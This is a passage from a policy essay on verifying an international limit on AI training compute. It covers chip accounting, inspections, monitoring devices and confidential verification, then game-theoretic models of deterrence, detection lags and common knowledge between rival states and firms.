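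The AI Futures Project, which has proposed a verified agreement between the United States and China called Plan A, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers' customer records could be used to trace the rest. In notes to a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing power is in large sites that owners could declare.

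The missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips out of roughly 20 million. If these were about as fast as H100s, they could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^27 in a little over three months. Putting them all in one place would create a 300 MW site that satellites should find, and spreading them out would slow the run and involve more people. An accounting gap of this size is therefore a moderate problem for a limit of 10^27 FLOP and a severe one for a limit of 10^24, which a few hundred of the missing chips could exceed in a few months.

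### Inspectors on site

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, without new technology. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure nobody removed the chips. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaties. Inspectors could also stay permanently. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

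Counting chips shows how much computing power a site has. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors need monitoring devices or access to code and records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors can't get a clear answer, they can require the owner to switch the chips off and then check that they stay off. This is crude because it also stops all the permitted work, but it lets inspectors verify a declared site without waiting for better technology.

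Undeclared sites need a different kind of inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No state has ever demanded one, so an AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would depend on a power that governments have so far been unwilling to use.

Random visits would avoid the need to accuse anyone. Parshall calculates how many visits the United States would need to find a run split among 16-chip clusters hidden well enough to go unnoticed in electricity records. He counts about 235,000 sites that could hide a cluster. If k sites contain one and inspectors visit a random fraction f of all the sites, the chance that they miss every cluster is roughly (1 − f)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this probability of missing them all must be 0.05.

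A run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 130 clusters, so inspectors would have to visit only 2.3% of the sites, or about 2,650 a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 clusters, which would raise the number of visits to about 24,000 a year. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Parshall does not calculate a figure for MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but his formula can be applied to it. He assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed, so two clusters could finish the run within two years. Inspectors would have to visit 78% of the sites, or about 91,000 a year. Smaller runs are harder to find because they use fewer clusters. Random inspection is therefore practical for finding the runs that most of the proposals would ban, but close to hopeless for finding a well-hidden run just above the strictest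 limit. Even the lower figures assume that inspectors recognise every cluster they visit and that the government supplies honest records.

### Devices that monitor the chips

Because permanent inspectors and access to code would be intrusive, much of the technical research is on devices that could check a data centre's work automatically. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They estimate that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to introduce, while new features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough of the world's chips. Neither side could easily prove that the new chip features contained no secret functions.

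The basic method is compute accounting. The owner of a data centre records what its chips did, and the verifier checks a sample of the records to establish that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Here, too, the accuracy required depends on the threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If 1% of that is unexplained, the missing 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP is far too little to break a limit of 10^27 but enough to break MIRI's. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because smaller ones can fall within the margin of error.

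Several projects in 2026 tested or designed parts of such a system. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of a single chip and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work. The detector caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a very small model. At the same false alarm rate per chip, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. The detector also needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, and Kimpson shows that it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts that recording. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a related idea to the power meter of a whole data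 centre, so far with simulated data.

Other designs record information directly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would log all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway should make it very hard to send a secretly trained model out through the monitored cables, though it would not stop the training run itself. The paper suggests that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

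A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the hardware if someone tampers with it. The processor could count operations and prove that certain kinds of work did not take place. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. About a year and a half later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no prototype existed.

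The monitoring hardware would cost little compared with the data centres themselves. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A would require several billion dollars for the first hardware and perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. The larger obstacle is that states have to agree to install it, and a non-party would have no obligation to do so.

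### Assurance and secrecy

States may refuse inspections even when the inspections would work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals rarely limit their weapons because monitoring must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being monitored. An agreement is possible only if the access needed for assurance is no greater than the access a state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of arms control to this trade-off in cases as different as Iraq after the Gulf War and the superpower rivalry of the Cold War.

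AI makes the conflict sharper in some ways. An inspector who can read a developer's code or copy its model's parameters could take most of what makes the developer competitive. The same data centre may also be used for military work. Checking a limit on total FLOP requires less access than checking how a developer trained its model. The MIRI draft requires a great deal of access, because it covers code and data as well.

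The main reply is confidential verification, which tries to let an inspector learn whether a training run broke the rule without learning anything else. The version that Harack and colleagues describe has four steps.

1. Equipment at the data centre turns each record of its work into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the data without revealing it. The verifier receives only the hashes.
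2. The verifier later picks some of them at random.
3. The owner sends the original data for those hashes to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes and check the work against the rules.
4. The verifier learns the result and nothing more.

A fairly small sample of records is enough to detect false ones. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record with 96% probability, however many records there are.

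If this works, it reduces how much a state has to expose for a given level of assurance, which makes an otherwise impossible agreement possible. But the neutral data centre is still a proposal, and each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with it. The method also protects a developer's secrets better than its buildings. A register of every large data centre would help a country planning to attack them, and hashes don't reduce that risk. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military sites, and studying whether states could put monitored data centres in containers and move them to undisclosed places. Moving them would make it harder for inspectors to track the chips, so part of Coe and Vaynman's problem remains.

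### What a rival company can see

Nearly all of this evidence goes to governments or treaty inspectors. A company that wants to know whether a competitor is training above the limit has much less evidence. It can buy satellite images, read building permits, research papers and job advertisements, and test the competitor's models after release, when training is already over.

The research group Epoch AI used public information to build a database of GPU clusters, which it estimated covered 10% to 20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025. Coverage ranged from 43% for Meta to none for Apple, and included only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Epoch AI later located the data centres that house about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Even if a company knew where every data centre was, it would not know what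 its competitors were running there.

Confidential verification would widen the gap, since it deliberately keeps the details from everyone. Suppose an American developer sees a large new data centre in China on a satellite image and suspects a forbidden run. Under a working agreement, the American government might know how many chips the site contained and whether its records were consistent, but the developer would know only what the government chose to announce. If the finding came from an informant or an intercepted message, the government would have good reason to keep the evidence secret, so the developer would have to take its word.

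## When the chance of being caught is enough to deter a secret run

Monitoring can deter a secret training run even if it isn't certain to detect it. A government considering cheating weighs what it would gain by cheating undetected against what it would lose if caught, and it may hold back even if it would probably get away with it.

### How much detection is enough

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan works out how good the monitoring has to be. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it, that have agreed to pause the development of more capable AI. Each decides whether to keep the pause or advance in secret. A country can end up with one of four payoffs:

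- C, if both countries pause
- T, if it advances and the other doesn't respond in time
- R, if both advance
- S, if it waits while the other advances

Gan assumes that T is the largest, followed by C, R and S, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring detects cheating at random times, at an average rate of m detections a month. Detection helps only if it comes within the response window of w months, in which case the other country restarts its own programme and both receive R. The model contains no fines or sanctions, so the only punishment for cheating is losing the agreement.

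The chance that w months pass without a finding is e^(−mw). If its rival complies, a country that cheats can therefore expect

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R,

while a country that complies gets C. Complying is at least as good if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms and dividing by w gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

The cost of monitoring drops out because both countries pay it in advance, whether or not they cheat.

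Gan's example uses invented values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all of this is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
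- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The logarithm in the condition is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month response window, deterrence needs about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. This gives only a 32% chance of a finding within the window, which is enough because a cheat would gain 0.7 if undetected (3.2 instead of 2.5) but lose 1.5 if caught (1.0 instead of 2.5). If each insider has an illustrative 1% yearly chance of reporting a secret project, about 38 insiders would create that 32% chance.

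This kind of deterrence offers little protection if it fails. A country that tried to break out anyway, perhaps because it valued strategic control more than its rival realised, would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as many findings, ln(10)/12 or about 0.19 a month.

The threat to restart must also be believable. It is in the example, because the country that discovers the cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. But if racing is dangerous enough, waiting is better even when the other side has cheated. Gan repeats the calculation with the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At the start of the pause, the leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than race it, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six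 months of safety research, and cooperation can last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race ends in catastrophe only 28% of the time, cooperation brings little benefit and fails almost immediately at the same monitoring cost.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

Better monitoring costs more, and each country will pay only as much as the agreement is worth to it. In the example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and each country pays 27 times m for monitoring, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Even at that limit, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

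An agreement is possible only if the monitoring rate needed for deterrence, 0.383/w, stays below the limit of 0.0556. The response window, w, must therefore be at least 6.89 months.

The window shrinks during the pause, even if everyone complies. A follower that cheated from the start would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. That is twice its original lag, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The gap in capability stays the same while both comply, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and closes the gap sooner.

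| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the agreement can't last beyond that point. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as this agreement could last.

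The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. Closer rivals have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the baseline cost.

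States could also make cooperation last longer. If the agreement required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors could verify this, cooperation would become safer and could last until month 25.5. Under Gan's equations, the window would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing. A treaty that limited both the number of chips and the size of training runs should therefore last longer than one that limited only the runs.

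The model treats a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a full 36-month pause gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. The window matters as much as Gan suggests only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

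### How long cheating can stay hidden

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a similar problem between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. If either firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", where both advance only as fast as safety research does.

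In one version of the model, a firm's work stays hidden until it deploys the resulting AI, after a lag of L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to full speed builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can see anything. The rival then starts racing too but can't close the gap, because neither firm can exceed full speed.

Whether pacing survives depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two possible gains from racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's full-speed progress lowers them. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the risk of disaster is below this amount, both firms prefer to race, which is another case of Deadlock, and pacing fails no matter how short the lag is.

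A firm gains more by racing alone, because its rival's slower progress reduces its profits less quickly. Its own extra progress adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth. If the risk is at least (1 − g)α, the upper level, racing isn't worthwhile even if the rival never finds out, so pacing can survive at any lag. Between the two levels, racing is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for long enough. Pacing then survives up to a critical lag, provided the risk never rises above the upper level. Fudenberg and Koh sustain pacing with a simple threat that each firm will pace only until it sees the other racing, and then race forever.

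Some invented numbers show how the critical lag varies. Suppose α is 40% a year, β is 30%, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 20% a year. The two levels of risk are then 5% and 20% a year. For a constant risk, the formula gives these limits:

| Yearly risk of disaster once AI gets ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing can survive |
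|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | About 5 months |
| 10% | About 2 years and 4 months |
| 15% | Almost 6 years |
| 20% or more | Any lag |

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more dangerous the race, the longer cheating can stay hidden without destroying cooperation. In Gan's model, too much danger can undermine an agreement. Gan's countries always gain something from a successful breakout, so their agreement depends on a believable threat to restart the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need no such threat when the risk is high enough, because a firm that races alone mostly endangers itself.

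Slow detection can have worse effects than a single breakout. An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can't start again and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, both firms may keep going forever, which makes disaster certain. Each would be willing to stop if the other followed quickly, but the first to stop falls behind during the delay and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. When the delay is short, both firms stop soon after the point where going further is no longer worthwhile.

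Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by revealing companies' internal progress before deployment, for example by having evaluators from an outside group such as METR work inside them. For a limit on training runs, the relevant lag would begin when a forbidden run starts. A large cluster could pass MIRI's limit within days, so inspectors would be unlikely to detect such a run before it finished. But a run just over the limit might be far from decisive, so the lag should be compared with the time the cheat needs to turn its new models into an advantage that others can't reverse.

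Both papers model only two players, so they leave out any third state or company that might catch up while two rivals hold back. Gan also assumes a single round of decisions, a 12-month window to respond if the leader breaks out, and a fixed rate of compute growth. Fudenberg and Koh assume identical firms, a lag that both know, steady safety progress that neither firm can change, and no government that could punish a cheat. In both models, racing remains a possible outcome even when cooperation could last, because a player that expects the other to race will race too.

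Neither model allows for false accusations. In Gan's model, findings are always true and public, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, each firm sees exactly what its rival did once the lag has passed. Real monitoring would sometimes be wrong, and much of it would be secret.

### An experiment with unreliable monitoring

Laboratory experiments can test what people do when monitoring makes mistakes. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma over and over. Each round had a 10% chance of being the last, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. The experiment compared three kinds of monitoring:

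| Monitoring | What a player learned after each round |
|---|---|
| Perfect | What the other player had done |
| Public | A signal about each player's choice, 90% reliable and visible to both |
| Private | Only the signal about the other player's choice, also 90% reliable |

All three versions had the same expected payoffs. The payoffs under perfect monitoring also had the same amount of random variation, so that only the information differed.

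With a 10% error rate, 19% of rounds in which both players cooperate produce at least one false alarm. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates has a 65% chance of appearing to cheat at least once. If players retaliated after every bad signal, cooperation between two honest players would soon break down.

Cooperation is also harder when signals are private. If a player sees a bad signal and retaliates, the retaliation looks unprovoked to the other player, who doesn't know about the signal. Ignoring the signal may be wiser, but players who always ignored bad signals would have no protection against real cheating. In theory, cooperation under private monitoring requires intricate strategies in which players choose at random between retaliating and ignoring the signal.

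Aoyagi and colleagues nevertheless found that people cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under perfect or public monitoring. Players adapted their strategies to the monitoring. The most common cooperative strategies were to punish the first betrayal under perfect monitoring, and to tolerate a bad signal before punishing under the two unreliable kinds. Players were also more willing to resume cooperation under public monitoring than under private.

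States designing a treaty have the same choice. Intelligence resembles private monitoring because a government may have evidence that it can't show to the country it suspects. Joint inspections with shared results are closer to public monitoring. The experiment suggests that states could tolerate an occasional false alarm if they responded to a single suspicious report by investigating rather than ending the agreement.

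But the players risked little by being lenient. If one of them cheated, the other lost some of one round's earnings and could usually respond in the next. A state that waited for a second warning might use up most of the time it had to respond. In general, how well cooperation holds up depends on both how precise the monitoring is and how much the players value the future. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on players' incentives from these two factors and how much the payoffs vary. A country that expects one breakout to settle everything has little reason to value future cooperation.

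The results also may not hold for groups larger than two. Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which people kept changing partners within groups of 6 or 14. Each person could see only what their own partner did, and the groups failed to sustain cooperation, although in theory they could have.

### When more information increases the danger

Besides showing whether a rival is complying, monitoring can reveal how capable the rival is, and that knowledge may make a race safer or more dangerous.

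*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skip precautions.

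*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this conclusion depends on how the race is won. In the 2016 model, the team with the highest performance always wins. In the 2023 model, two states compete and luck also affects who wins. Each state has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so choosing more safety lowers its performance. The winner then uses the technology, which causes a disaster for both states with probability 1 − s.

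Luck matters less in a race with higher "decisiveness", a number that measures how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins about 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 10.

When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case they compete less and can put more effort into safety. Or they may find that they are close, and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless a small lead is almost certain to bring victory. Revealing capabilities therefore usually lowers the risk, but raises it in that case, which is also when a secret breakout would be most tempting.

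The Manhattan Project put speed ahead of caution partly because the United States did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

These models describe races without an agreement. An agreement could use confidential verification, which would require states to prove that they are within the limit but not to reveal how advanced they are. This could reassure a rival without showing it that the race was close.

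Even information about compliance can backfire. In one version of the model in *Racing to Ruin*, each firm fears that its rival might be reckless and never stop. Two firms that would rather stop could do so at the same moment, each trusting the other to stop too. But if detection is quick, each is tempted to continue a little longer and stop only after it sees the other stop, and if both wait, neither stops.

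In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection is slow, the firms can stop together. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units of time, the temptation to wait is too strong, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.56, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first, because a rival that is willing to stop will soon see this and follow. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than no improvement. An agreement could reduce this problem by having inspectors confirm both sides' positions before a common stopping date, so that neither side gains by waiting.

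### The claim that restraint is always a mistake

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, argues that pausing is a "robustly dominated strategy" for any rational state, however dangerous superintelligence may be. A strategy is dominated if another choice is at least as good whatever happens and sometimes better. If the essay were right, monitoring could never make a pause work.

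The central argument uses a decision rule called minimax regret, under which a state chooses the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what the state gets and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. If a state pauses and its rival secretly builds superintelligence, the state loses an enormous prize and falls under its rival's power. If it cheats and others catch it, it suffers sanctions or an attack, which the essay treats as a much smaller loss, so under this rule the state should cheat.

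The argument shows only that one cautious decision rule favours cheating when the possible losses have these sizes. That rule ignores probabilities, so a remote chance that a rival will break out counts as much as a likely one. The argument doesn't show that cheating is always better than pausing, because by the essay's own account, a state that cheats and gets caught does worse than it would have done by pausing.

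The sizes of the losses are also open to dispute. A commenter on the essay argued that AI itself might be the winner, in which case the country that cheated would lose along with everyone else. Suppose the present situation is worth 0, winning is worth 10, subordination to a rival −10, and a disaster that destroys everyone −100. The greatest regret from pausing is then 20, when a rival wins a race that the state could have won. The greatest regret from cheating is 100, when the state causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, so under the same rule the state should now pause. The essay's author replied that the argument does assume the prize has a positive value, and that a possible catastrophe turns it into a lottery.

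The essay also claims that a state can pause only if it is almost certain that its rival won't cheat. In an assurance game, however, the confidence a state needs falls as the shared danger grows. If that danger is five times the gain from cheating, more than 20% confidence that the rival won't cheat is enough.

Rivals can cooperate even when their game is certain to end eventually. Every match in the experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues was certain to end, and cooperation was still possible in theory and common in practice. This contradicts the essay's argument that superintelligence would undermine cooperation by removing any chance that the game will go on forever. The essay makes a stronger point that a player could choose to end the game by winning it. Gan's model includes this possibility, since an unanswered breakout is final, but an agreement can still hold if the chance of timely detection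 is high enough.

Much therefore depends on detection, which the essay considers hopeless because a secret project would look just like ordinary software development or safety research until it succeeded. The essay also argues that retaliation is useless if the project secures a decisive lead before anyone detects it. This is correct and agrees with Gan's formula, in which the required monitoring grows without limit as the window approaches zero. The argument about disguise applies better to research than to large training runs, which leave more physical traces.

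The author concedes that restrictions on chip factories and data centres are easier to check than restrictions on software, but objects that the decisive threshold is capability. A compute limit assumes that dangerous capability will continue to require a lot of compute. This objection stands even if the others are answered. If better algorithms made a decisive system possible below the limit, inspectors could verify full compliance and still miss the breakout.

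The commenter also raised a problem that would arise late in a successful pause. As researchers learned how to build powerful AI safely, the danger that had restrained everyone would shrink, and the temptation to be first would return. Fudenberg and Koh's results are consistent with this. In the illustration above, cutting the yearly risk from 15% to 6% reduces the longest tolerable lag from almost six years to about five months. Monitoring that was fast enough at the start of a pause might therefore be too slow by the time the pause could safely end.

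## Why it matters that everyone knows the rule is general and is kept

Good monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, two rivals who would both gain by holding back may still race because each expects the other to. So an agreement also depends on what governments believe about one another.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account of behaviour that rests on such expectations in his 1969 book *Convention*. Drivers in France keep to the right because they expect other drivers to do so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) sets out, a regular pattern of behaviour is a convention for Lewis if

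- everyone conforms to it
- everyone expects everyone else to conform
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do
- there is an alternative, such as driving on the left, that everyone would prefer in the same way if nearly everyone followed it

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Mutual knowledge is weaker because it requires only that everyone knows it. If each student in a class has privately heard that the teacher will be late, they have mutual knowledge, but each may think the others don't know. Once a student tells the whole class, it becomes common knowledge.

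For a limit on training runs, it also matters what each government believes the others know. Suppose two governments comply and each knows that the other does, but one wrongly believes that its rival suspects it of cheating. That government has reason to expect its rival to resume training soon, so it has a motive to resume first.

A training limit in an assurance game is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, but not quite one, because two racing governments would each be glad if the other stopped, whereas nobody wants another driver to switch sides when everyone drives on the left. The limit does fit Peter Vanderschraaf's broader definition, which requires only that each person would lose by departing from the pattern alone, that everyone knows people follow it, and that people would have followed another if their beliefs about each other had been different.

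### Coverage and compliance

A government deciding whether to hold back its developers needs to know both whether the rule covers every developer that could break it in a way that matters and whether those developers follow it, because either can be true without the other.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a party. The list of members was public, so everyone knew the ban covered the Soviet Union. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet government secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

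The reverse happened with nuclear tests. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. Large tests in the atmosphere were hard to hide, so each could be fairly confident that the others had stopped. But no treaty bound them, and France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and cited the French tests among its reasons.

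Some invented numbers show how the two questions combine. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that the limit covers its most dangerous rival. It puts the chance that the rival will hold back at 90% if covered and 10% if not. The chance of restraint is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. Perfect compliance by covered developers would raise this only to 64%. Making the government 95% sure that the rival is covered, with no improvement in compliance, would raise it to 86%.

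Rawls (1999) makes a similar distinction about whole societies in *A Theory of Justice*. In what he calls a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too, and people generally know that the main institutions satisfy those principles.

Rawls separates two obstacles to cooperation. In the isolation problem, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. In the assurance problem, people are willing to contribute if they are confident that others will. Penalties help with both, but in the assurance problem they mainly persuade honest people that others won't take advantage of them. Rawls thinks a government might need penalties for this purpose even if it hardly ever had to impose one.

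His solution relies on a sovereign, and states have no sovereign above them. *What is Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) instead models a legal order in which ordinary participants do all the enforcing. A seller can cheat either of two buyers, and the buyers can respond only by refusing to trade. One buyer's boycott is costly and isn't enough to deter the seller, so neither buyer wants to boycott alone. They therefore need a shared way to classify conduct as wrongful or not, and some institution has to supply it.

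The model helps explain why laws tend to be general, public and stable. A buyer has a reason to join a boycott on someone else's behalf if the same rule protects that buyer too. In an earlier version, Hadfield and Weingast find that law can coordinate enforcement only if its classifications are unambiguous.

States enforcing a training limit would be in much the same position as the buyers. If Japan considered a Chinese run illegal and Germany considered it a permitted series of smaller runs, some countries would impose sanctions and others would keep trading. A definition that settles such cases in advance would help even if the exact threshold were somewhat arbitrary. An exemption for American and Chinese military projects would probably weaken enforcement, because other countries would have less reason to accept losses to defend a rule that didn't protect them.

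### How messages can fail to create confidence

Governments might try to reach common knowledge by exchanging confidential assurances. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that even a long exchange can fail to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's version has two friends choosing where to have dinner, but the friends could also be two governments, A and B.

Both governments initially believe there is a 49% chance that the last unregulated developer will accept the limit. Government A then privately learns whether it has. If the developer hasn't accepted, both governments do best to advance. If it has, each government gets 2 when both restrain and 0 when both advance. When only one restrains, it gets −4 and the other gets 0.

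A sends B a message only if the developer has accepted. Their computers then automatically confirm every message they receive, including confirmations. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

1. If the developer hasn't accepted, A sends nothing and advances.
2. Suppose B receives nothing. Either the developer hasn't accepted or A's message went astray. B thinks there is at least a 51% chance that A is advancing. Restraint would give B at most 0.49 × 2 − 0.51 × 4, or about −1, so B advances.
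3. Suppose A sends the message but gets no confirmation. Either the message went astray, so that B is advancing for the reason in step 2, or the confirmation did. A lost message is slightly more likely, because B could send a confirmation only if the message arrived. Restraint again gives A about −1 at best. A advances even though it knows that the developer has accepted.
4. Suppose B receives the message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that A never received B's confirmation. A would then be advancing for the reason in step 3, so B advances too.

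The same reasoning applies to every later message. After 17 confirmations, both governments still advance, just as they would have without any communication. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) describe common knowledge as necessary for perfect coordination, and no finite number of unreliable messages produces it.

Rubinstein himself thought this result conflicted with how people would behave. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blames the assumption that both players are rational and that this is common knowledge. If B thinks it likely enough that A will cooperate after a few messages, B can cooperate too, and the chain of reasoning fails.

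The governments could do better without any confirmations. If A sends one message and no reply is possible, A can choose restraint and expect B to do the same if the message arrives. With the payoffs above, this is worthwhile for A as long as the chance of the message getting lost is less than one in three. Once B receives the message, it knows that A has chosen restraint. When replies are automatic, A has a reason for doubt if no reply arrives.

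Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that a weaker requirement can be enough, by replacing knowledge with belief of at least a given probability, p. A fact is common p-belief if each person gives it a probability of at least p, each is at least that confident that the others do too, and so on at every further level. Common knowledge implies common p-belief for every p, but a fact can be common 0.9-belief while everyone has some doubt about it. Monderer and Samet found that players can coordinate in the version without replies if p is high enough.

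### How much confidence is enough

The level of belief that a government needs depends on its payoffs. As before, a state gets C if both restrain, T if it advances alone, R if both advance and S if it restrains alone. If the state thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, it can expect

p × C + (1 − p) × S from restraint

and

p × T + (1 − p) × R from advancing.

Restraint is at least as good if p × (C − T) ≥ (1 − p) × (R − S). Suppose that C is larger than T and R is larger than S, as in an assurance game. Solving for p then gives the critical belief:

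p* = (R − S) / ((C − T) + (R − S)).

The numerator is what the state loses if it holds back while its rival advances. If this loss is small compared with the gain from joint restraint, the state can hold back even when it is quite unsure that its rival will do the same.

If C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, as in Gan's example, but advancing alone gives only T = 2.0, the critical belief is 0.4/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.44. If it is common p-belief that the agreement is in force, with p at least 0.44, both states can restrain and neither has a reason to deviate. They may still race if each expects the other to.

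With Gan's original value of T = 3.2, no belief about its rival gives a state enough reason to comply. A state certain of its rival's restraint gets 2.5 by complying and 3.2 by cheating, so public proof of that restraint would only confirm that cheating is better for it. Common knowledge can't make compliance the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement has to change the payoffs first.

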